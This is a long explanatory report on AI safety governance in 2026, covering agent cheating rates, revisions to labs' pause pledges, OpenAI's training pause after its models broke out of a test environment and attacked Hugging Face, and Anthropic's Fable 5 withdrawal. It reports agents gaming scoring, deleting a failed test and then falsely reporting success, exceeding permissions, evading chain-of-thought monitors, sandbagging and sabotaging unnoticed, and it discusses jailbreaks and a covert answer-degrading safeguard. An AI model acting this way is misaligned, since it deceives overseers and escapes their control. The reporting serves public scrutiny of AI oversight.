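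In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing its own comparison of how often agents cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the system that scores the work and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and then finished without reporting it. Faisal gives results for models from several companies:

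| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences between models mean little because there were only 25 scenarios. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, so a permission that is reasonable for one model may be reckless for another. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

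A reviewer that checks for dangerous actions may miss cheating. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions and found that agents seriously overstated their success in about 2 percent of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion complete. The deletion endangered nothing outside the project, so a reviewer looking for leaks and lost databases would have had little reason to object. Such false reports are a problem for people who have stopped approving each step, because they depend heavily on the agent's final report.

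Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, saying the change would make models such as Opus 5 more practical to leave running for hours. Gray Swan's figure of 14.1 percent for Opus 5 came out almost four months later, after Anthropic had released a successor that cheated less.

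## How AI companies rewrote their pledges to pause

In a safety framework, a company promises not to build or release a model under certain conditions, whereas approval prompts limit a product that people already use. Several leading developers have made such promises since 2023, and some later made them depend on what their rivals do.

### How a framework stops a model

The company tests its new models against its capability thresholds. If a model crosses one, or the company can't rule that out, the company must have the required safeguards in place. If the safeguards aren't in place, the company stops training or withholds the model until they are.

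A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards for such a model include security against theft and classifiers that block dangerous questions. The security is needed because a thief could run the model without the classifiers. Without a pledge to pause, a company whose model crossed the threshold before these safeguards were ready would know it was taking a risk but would not have to do anything about it.

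Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* restates the original pledge as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company has measures that keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic had to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

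The pledge had some effect. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to build better classifiers, and in May 2025 the company applied its stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for the first time. It applied the safeguards even when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the pledge's first version.

### Nine versions in under three years

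Anthropic has revised its framework repeatedly, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes a log of the changes. These are the ones that bear most on when the company must stop or add safeguards:

| Effective date | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | An ability to replicate autonomously now prompts more testing instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards. A new threshold covers AI that speeds up AI research. |
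| March 2025 | 2.1 | Anthropic drops a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before it reaches the current one. |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders. |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Anthropic ends its unconditional pledge to pause. |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | Anthropic clarifies that it may still pause whenever it thinks fit. |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Anthropic narrows the definition of the AI research threshold. |

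Anthropic gave safety reasons for most of the early changes. In 2024 it admitted finishing one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had led its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. That is plausible, and the three-day delay did little harm.

The May 2025 change is harder to judge. Anthropic gave a safety reason for it, arguing that someone seeking a biological weapon was more likely to use a jailbreak than a stolen model, so the few employees capable of theft hardly affected the risk. But Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the month it first had to meet it, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have reached the same conclusion if stopping insiders had been easy.

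None of these revisions removed the halt. According to GovAI, the commitment to pause survived in every version up to 2.2.

### The new conditions for delay

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Under the recommendations, a developer should make a strong argument for each threshold that its models won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

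The company now promises to delay its own work in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. In version 3.0, that term meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
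| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety | Delay as needed until its own precautions at least match theirs |

If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

Under these conditions, Anthropic promises no delay in the case that worries people most, in which a careless competitor is close behind or slightly ahead. Each promise also applies only when Anthropic has strong or clear evidence about its competitors. The company expects that it often won't have enough information, and in those cases it can continue. The 2023 pledge required a company without adequate safeguards to stop, regardless of what it knew about other companies.

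The latest known version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and keeps both conditions. It also includes a statement, added in April, that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which allows the company to pause but doesn't require it to.

In the July revision, Anthropic also decided that it would not cross the threshold if AI tools doubled the speed of research but other obstacles halved it, leaving overall progress at its old pace. Its reason was that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. This made the threshold harder to reach, but *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which the company determined that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, although it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably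 fell short.

The new promises may therefore apply soon, but they probably won't require much. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which makes it hard to show that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The promise about matching careful rivals doesn't apply if even one competitor has weak safeguards.

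### Similar conditions at other companies

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made its own requirements depend on what rivals did. In its first *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, it pledged not to deploy any model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, and to stop developing any model whose risk remained "critical". In April 2025 it added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

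OpenAI attached conditions to this clause. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The last condition prevents two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other, since each must remain stricter than the other. It does less to stop them from weakening their safeguards in response to a third company with no such rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of dangerous requests and a newcomer's stop 30 percent. OpenAI could lower its own to 40 percent and still be more protective. The only remaining limit would be its own judgment about overall risk, which depends on the contested argument that a danger matters less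 once it is available elsewhere. Even with this clause, OpenAI paused the training of its top models in 2026.

Google DeepMind made similar changes to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. In May 2024, the company wrote that if a model might reach a threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would pause development or deployment or take other steps to prevent that. In February 2025, it recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and added that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures. Anthropic's two-part structure of 2026 closely resembles this approach.

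Meta built the comparison with rivals into its risk threshold. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and other companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce the risk. If another company's model already enables the same attack, Meta's does not uniquely enable it, so Meta can continue without revising its framework or announcing an exception. This makes Meta's approach harder for outsiders to monitor than OpenAI's clause.

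### Anthropic's reasons about evidence

Anthropic published its reasons for version 3.0 on the day it took effect. Some are about what the company can measure or build, and others are about its rivals and governments.

Anthropic argues that its thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Once its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing those tests doesn't show that a model could help an amateur succeed in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous too. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

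This is a good reason to write better thresholds but a weaker reason to remove the halt. A company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous can treat it as dangerous, as Anthropic did with its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic doesn't dispute that, but it says ambiguous results make it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act, so even this reason depends partly on what others do.

Anthropic also argues that it may be unable to meet the highest safety levels alone. It cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, on protecting models against the most capable national intelligence agencies. RAND judged this level of security "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from the national security community.

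A pledge not to build something without adequate protection is meant for the case where that protection doesn't exist. A laboratory that promises to handle a virus only in a sealed room, and then finds that nobody can build the room, should not handle the virus. Anthropic's best reply is that it could have kept the pledge in name by defining the later safety levels so loosely that it would always pass. Instead, it admitted the problem before reaching those levels and announced the change, which allows outsiders to criticise it.

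### Anthropic's reasons about competition

Anthropic's central argument is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

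The argument against pausing alone depends on rivals carrying on much as before. Economic models of AI races differ on how much rivals would slow down in response. If rivals slow down even partly, a lone pause achieves something, and the careful company must weigh that benefit against what it loses.

The argument also assumes that the careful company does more good than harm by staying in front. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends this assumption with what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks candidates who choose Anthropic over other employers because of a responsible practice to tell those employers why, and the employers then become much more interested in the practice. He accepts that being ahead also accelerates the field.

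Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards both safer practices and superintelligence. If, as Mowshowitz believes, even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate, the gain in safety does not justify the race to superintelligence. Mowshowitz also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei concedes this in a footnote, though he thinks the effect is weaker. A company that can still influence others from second place loses less by keeping a pledge to pause.

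Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has since unilaterally postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its models against theft and improve their alignment. Amodei called this a "very substantial" delay in such a close race. The company evidently believes that a short pause by one developer can be worthwhile. This weakens the claim that competition leaves no room for restraint, though it doesn't refute the company's argument, which concerned longer, open-ended pauses.

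Anthropic's remaining reason is that governments did not act. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would prompt other companies and governments to require the same safeguards. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks, but Anthropic found that American federal policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

When governments are slow to act, companies have a reason to lobby harder, and arguably also to keep their own promises, since no law replaces them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) concludes instead that the industry should not be left to police itself. Karpf notes that when Amodei called for slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. On this view, it was a mistake to rely on a company's promise at all, and the 2026 rewrite is what one should expect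 from companies competing for customers and investors.

If Anthropic were the only company able to build such models, ambiguous tests would still justify rewriting the thresholds, and unattainable security would justify waiting for help, but neither would justify going ahead without the safeguards. Anthropic needs the competitive argument for that, so version 3.0 weakened a trust criterion mainly because of what rivals might do, not because of new evidence that its models were safe.

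Anthropic added some obligations in exchange. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and in some cases outside reviewers must examine a version with few or no redactions. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must both approve the report. These rules make a risky decision more visible and give more people a chance to object, but they do not specify a result that would stop the company.

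### The Future of Life Institute's index

The "moving goalpost" finding about four companies' pledges to pause comes from the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index. The institute's staff gather evidence from published documents and a company questionnaire, and sort it under headings such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. A panel of outside experts then grades each company. The December 2025 edition used 35 indicators.

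The institute has long campaigned on AI risk and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Readers can check the finding about the pledges without trusting the institute, by comparing versions of the companies' frameworks. The grades involve more judgment, and a different panel might assess the same documents differently.

The phrase "moving goalpost" also suggests that a company changed its rule because it was about to fall short. That fits Anthropic fairly well, since it rewrote its policy before reaching safety levels it doubted it could meet. But a drawback of an index built on published promises is that reviewers can record a clear fault when a company openly withdraws a strict pledge, while they have no withdrawal to record when a company never made one.

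### Proposals for joint limits

If companies loosen their pledges because they fear stopping alone, an agreement to slow down together might remove that fear. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps toward such an agreement. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for other companies.

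Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. He changed his mind after AI began to speed up AI research considerably and OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. He now believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic promises to match careful competitors only if it has strong evidence that they are careful. Evaluators working inside every laboratory could address this weakness in its policy by supplying that evidence. They could also help with the problem that Fudenberg and Koh identified in their models, where firms keep racing because they learn too late that a rival has stopped.

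Agreeing on the limits themselves is harder. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would find it hard even to slow its own work, let alone to get every leading developer to agree on how to slow down. Anthropic has scheduled a policy framework on the pace of development for 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

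On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation that would include a waiting period before a company may use a new leading model to improve its successors. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait after training each such model. The law would require 60 to 90 days, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), which cites Reuters. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the 14 days grossly inadequate and compares them to a driver slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

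The difference between the two periods roughly measures the effect of competition. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from its most dangerous stage. Waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days. Waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the lower end of the extra time that Amodei wants. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

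OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, asked leading developers to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to prove their safeguards worked before crossing each limit, and the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew.

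OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after its initial training. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's results as loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems when loss reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

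Such a number is much easier to obtain than the result of a long laboratory trial, and a company can estimate it before knowing what a model will be able to do. But OpenAI measures it on its own unpublished code. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's figures and pointed out that companies' scores are not comparable because each company tests on different code. Two companies could therefore agree on a limit of 0.7 and stop at quite different levels of ability.

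Kaplan also warned that a limit on initial training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful outputs, and that this might be more dangerous. His figures show how much that stage can add, as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Under a limit based only on perplexity, a company could have gone from GPT-4o to o1 without using any of its allowance.

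## OpenAI's training pause in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Over the next six weeks, OpenAI paused part of its training, found that its next model might have reached the most dangerous level in its safety framework, added safeguards and released the model. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had never before paused development over safety. The episode is therefore a rare chance to compare what a company's safety framework requires with what the company did when following it was expensive.

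### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. The company used the time to harden its research systems, test them with attacks and extend its monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Reinforcement learning was a sensible stage to stop because rewards during one training run may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the break-in, according to an OpenAI investigation reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

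OpenAI reported a second problem on 7 August. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the break-in, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It stopped any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 18 August it disclosed the two-week pause, which had already ended, and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first warning.

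Strong evidence supported the Critical rating. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra found and exploited two others that were previously unknown. In expert-led assessments, it also turned unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system into working attacks.

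OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the only figure it gave was that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. That percentage varies considerably between kinds of work and does not apply to all of OpenAI's computing. Forlini gives an outside estimate of $4 million to $15 million for the computing used to investigate the break-in. Neither figure includes sales lost to the delay or ground lost to competitors, the losses most likely to tempt a company to restart early.

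### What the framework required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. For such a model, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified the safeguards and security standards that this level demands. The framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

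OpenAI's own posts show how much it actually stopped:

| Work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Paused for two weeks after the break-in |
| The largest reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Held until 28 August |
| Astra training and tests below the new security bar | Paused until moved to safer systems |
| Astra training and tests that met the bar | Continued |
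| Smaller training runs | Mostly continued under stricter controls, with some still on hold on 1 September |
| Customer products and other research | Continued |

OpenAI's written policy calls for halting development of a model that has reached the Critical level. OpenAI was stricter than this in one respect, because it acted when it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level. But it slowed development and never fully halted it.

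OpenAI can defend this by pointing to the word "specified". The halt lasts only until the company has specified suitable standards, and by 18 August it had defined stronger security requirements and begun to put them in place. That reading makes the promise weak, since a company can write a standard long before it can meet it. The passage on minimising risk during development is stricter, and OpenAI's rule that Astra work could continue only if it met the new controls is a reasonable way to apply it. OpenAI therefore kept to a permissive reading of its framework, and made a real sacrifice to do so. It justified going ahead by citing its new safeguards and did not invoke the clause that lets it adjust its requirements in response to a rival's conduct.

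OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while part of its training was on hold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company's reason was that models were approaching thresholds that had been hypothetical when it wrote most of the document in 2023. This reason concerns safety, and the changes OpenAI described at the time, such as more monitoring and earlier safeguards, were all stricter. Still, when a company revises its rules while applying them, it is harder to tell later whether it followed them.

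### The decision to restart

OpenAI stated conditions for restarting the largest run beforehand, but it named no score to reach and no result that would keep the run on hold. On 18 August it wrote that it would first use smaller training runs and tests to assess how the model behaved, check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment". It repeated this wording on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and said the run was still on hold. The run restarted two days later, and OpenAI said this was because the new safety and security requirements were in place.

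The restart may well have been justified. Staff can check some of the requirements directly, such as whether a training environment has a path to the internet, but evidence of alignment comes in degrees. Without a pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI restarted because the smaller runs had gone well enough or because the delay had become too expensive. OpenAI published test results for the version of Astra it was about to release, but the restarted run was meant to produce later versions, which might behave differently.

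OpenAI was much more precise about stopping. When its monitoring system raises the most severe kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Before the break-in, the burden of proof seems to have been on anyone who wanted to stop. Axios reported that on 27 June a security tool warned of suspicious activity by agents, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue.

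OpenAI itself judged that its conditions were met. Under the framework, a group of the company's own leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Two independent research groups investigated the models' behaviour in the break-in. Government agencies and safety groups were also to help test Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. But OpenAI's announcements mention no outside body whose approval it needed. On 26 August the company was still working on clearer rules for who could stop a run or approve restarting it.

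### Warnings and shrinking test windows

The most direct evidence of commercial pressure comes from the months before the break-in, when two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. The New York Times viewed the messages, and Business Standard carried its report as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

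Those executives left the checks unchanged while the models grew more capable, which has much the same effect as loosening them. In its account of the break-in, OpenAI partly supports the employees by conceding that some early signals should have led to a faster response. But it blames weaknesses in how staff passed on warnings and does not mention release dates. The emails do not cover the August restart, so they show that deadlines had outweighed caution at OpenAI earlier in the year, but not that they did so again in August.

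Complaints about rushed testing go back to at least April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quoted one tester who called this "reckless", and linked the haste to competition from Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. The Decoder reported that Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

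Pre-release testing has shortened across the industry, not just at OpenAI, according to Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models for others. He said in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* that independent evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model and now sometimes get as little as five days. As an evaluator, Canal has a business interest in longer tests, and his five-day figure describes the worst cases, not the average. But the drop is large and consistent with what OpenAI's testers told the Financial Times.

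Automation makes up for only part of the lost time. A company can rerun a fixed set of tests in hours, but people have to read what the model did and invent new tests to find failures nobody anticipated. OpenAI's models attacked surrounding systems during a cybersecurity evaluation before the company wrote a test for that behavior.

Some commercial pressure favoured the pause, because a company that competes for researchers can lose them by appearing careless. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Freedman also expected market pressures to help determine how long such efforts last. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing for expected share offerings, and Anthropic had said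 days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

OpenAI slowed down while its closest competitor did not, which counts against the view that no company can pause unless its competitors do too. But OpenAI had limited how much it stood to lose. Early in the slowdown, it said it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The tests could therefore change the release date and the safeguards, but were never likely to lead to cancellation.

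### Whether Astra behaves better or hides more

OpenAI's case for releasing Astra rests on comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before it and one of the two involved in the break-in:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cybersecurity requests that used jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding systems when given extremely hard hacking tasks | 56% | 0% |

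The second test recreated the conditions of the July break-in, without the safeguards that customers' versions have. The strength of a zero result depends on the number of attempts. After 100 clean attempts, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. OpenAI had also concentrated on teaching Astra to respect restrictions of this kind, so the test is better evidence about a repeat of July than about a new kind of failure. The company warned that future incidents might not resemble the July break-in.

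On release day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported a broader comparison, which simulated more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

According to the same document, Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

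This makes the halved number of flags ambiguous. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitors caught 80 of them, then flagged Astra in 40. If the monitors still caught 80 percent of cases, Astra misbehaved in 50 tasks, half as many as Sol. If they caught only 40 percent, Astra misbehaved in 100 tasks, as many as Sol, but was better at avoiding notice.

METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had anticipated this difficulty in its June assessment of Sol. It wrote that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. In METR's view, distinguishing real improvement from evasion takes deep access to a company's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test does not provide.

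OpenAI replies that Astra evaded its monitors mostly when testers instructed it to, and that it found no sign of the model hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. The test based on the break-in also supports OpenAI's position, because it measured what Astra did, and an attack on another system is visible whatever the model writes about it. But Astra could have behaved well only because it recognised the test, and METR had found that Sol reasoned a good deal about whether and how it was being evaluated. Astra probably behaves better than Sol in the situations OpenAI thought to test, but the company has less reason to be confident that it would notice if Astra misbehaved elsewhere.

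### The limits on Astra at release

OpenAI released Astra with more constraints than its earlier models had. It reserved the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers and made the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. A monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools for a customer, and can stop a task partway through. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI may then ask the user to review the action before the task continues. For customers who reach the model through their own software, the task stops. User review may add little protection if users approve actions as readily as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, who let through most of the dangerous commands they saw.

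OpenAI expected these safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend", and it plans to reduce unnecessary interruptions and give more security professionals access to Astra's advanced abilities. It announced this relaxation before the model was on sale, and did not say how few attacks the safeguards would have to miss before it relaxed them.

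## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers on 9 June 2026 and had to withdraw it three days later, after an order from the US government. This was two months before OpenAI slowed its work on Astra. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier.

### One model sold as two products

In April 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to a small group of organisations that defend important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse, a trust criterion with no defined threshold.

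By June, Anthropic judged that it had met the criterion, and it released one underlying model under two names. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to anyone, while Mythos 5 lacked the cybersecurity safeguards and went to the Glasswing partners.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in brief testing, and might have succeeded with more time. Anthropic replied that nobody can rule out such jailbreaks, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch. The testing was substantial, but outsiders couldn't tell what result would have delayed the launch.

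Fable's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. According to the system card, the safety document Anthropic published with the model, Fable therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks.

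### The safety margin and the complaints

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it calls this a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable's margin was much larger than any earlier model's.

The margin makes jailbreaks less useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 and that real danger starts at 70. If it blocks everything above 70, a jailbreak that lowers scores by 20 points lets through requests with true scores as high as 90. If it blocks everything above 40, the same jailbreak lets through nothing above 60, so the attacker gets only harmless answers. However, the lower threshold also blocks honest users' harmless requests that score between 40 and 70.

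Anthropic wrote that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". Its hurry to launch therefore led it to open a model of this class to more people but restrict more of what Fable would answer.

The classifiers fired in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but they mainly affected people in a few fields. For instance, Fable passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, a limit that Anthropic revised in August. Many users complained that the safeguards were too broad. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called them "a little too trigger-happy".

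Business customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate jailbreaks and false positives. Anthropic acknowledged that this policy hurt its relations with customers.

### The hidden safeguard

The angriest complaints concerned a safeguard that users couldn't see. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a paragraph about it in the 319-page system card. For requests related to advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure that trains large models, Fable would give less effective answers without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

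The small percentage did little to reassure people, because a user who got a poor answer could no longer tell whether the model had made a mistake or the safeguard had weakened the answer. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, also objected that Anthropic would use its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. The safeguard did protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors.

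Anthropic apologised and changed course within two days of the launch. It explained that making a visible safeguard robust takes time because users can probe it, and that an invisible one could be narrower, cause few false positives and ship sooner (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

After the change, which followed complaints, Fable openly handed flagged requests to Opus 4.8, so users received an ordinary answer from a weaker model instead of a deliberately spoiled answer. Customers who reached the model through their own software got a reason for each refusal. Anthropic did not loosen the restriction on AI development work, and it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

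### How an order about foreigners shut out everyone

Amazon researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards, and on the evening of 11 June the company called government officials about it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

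Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Anthropic received a formal order from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

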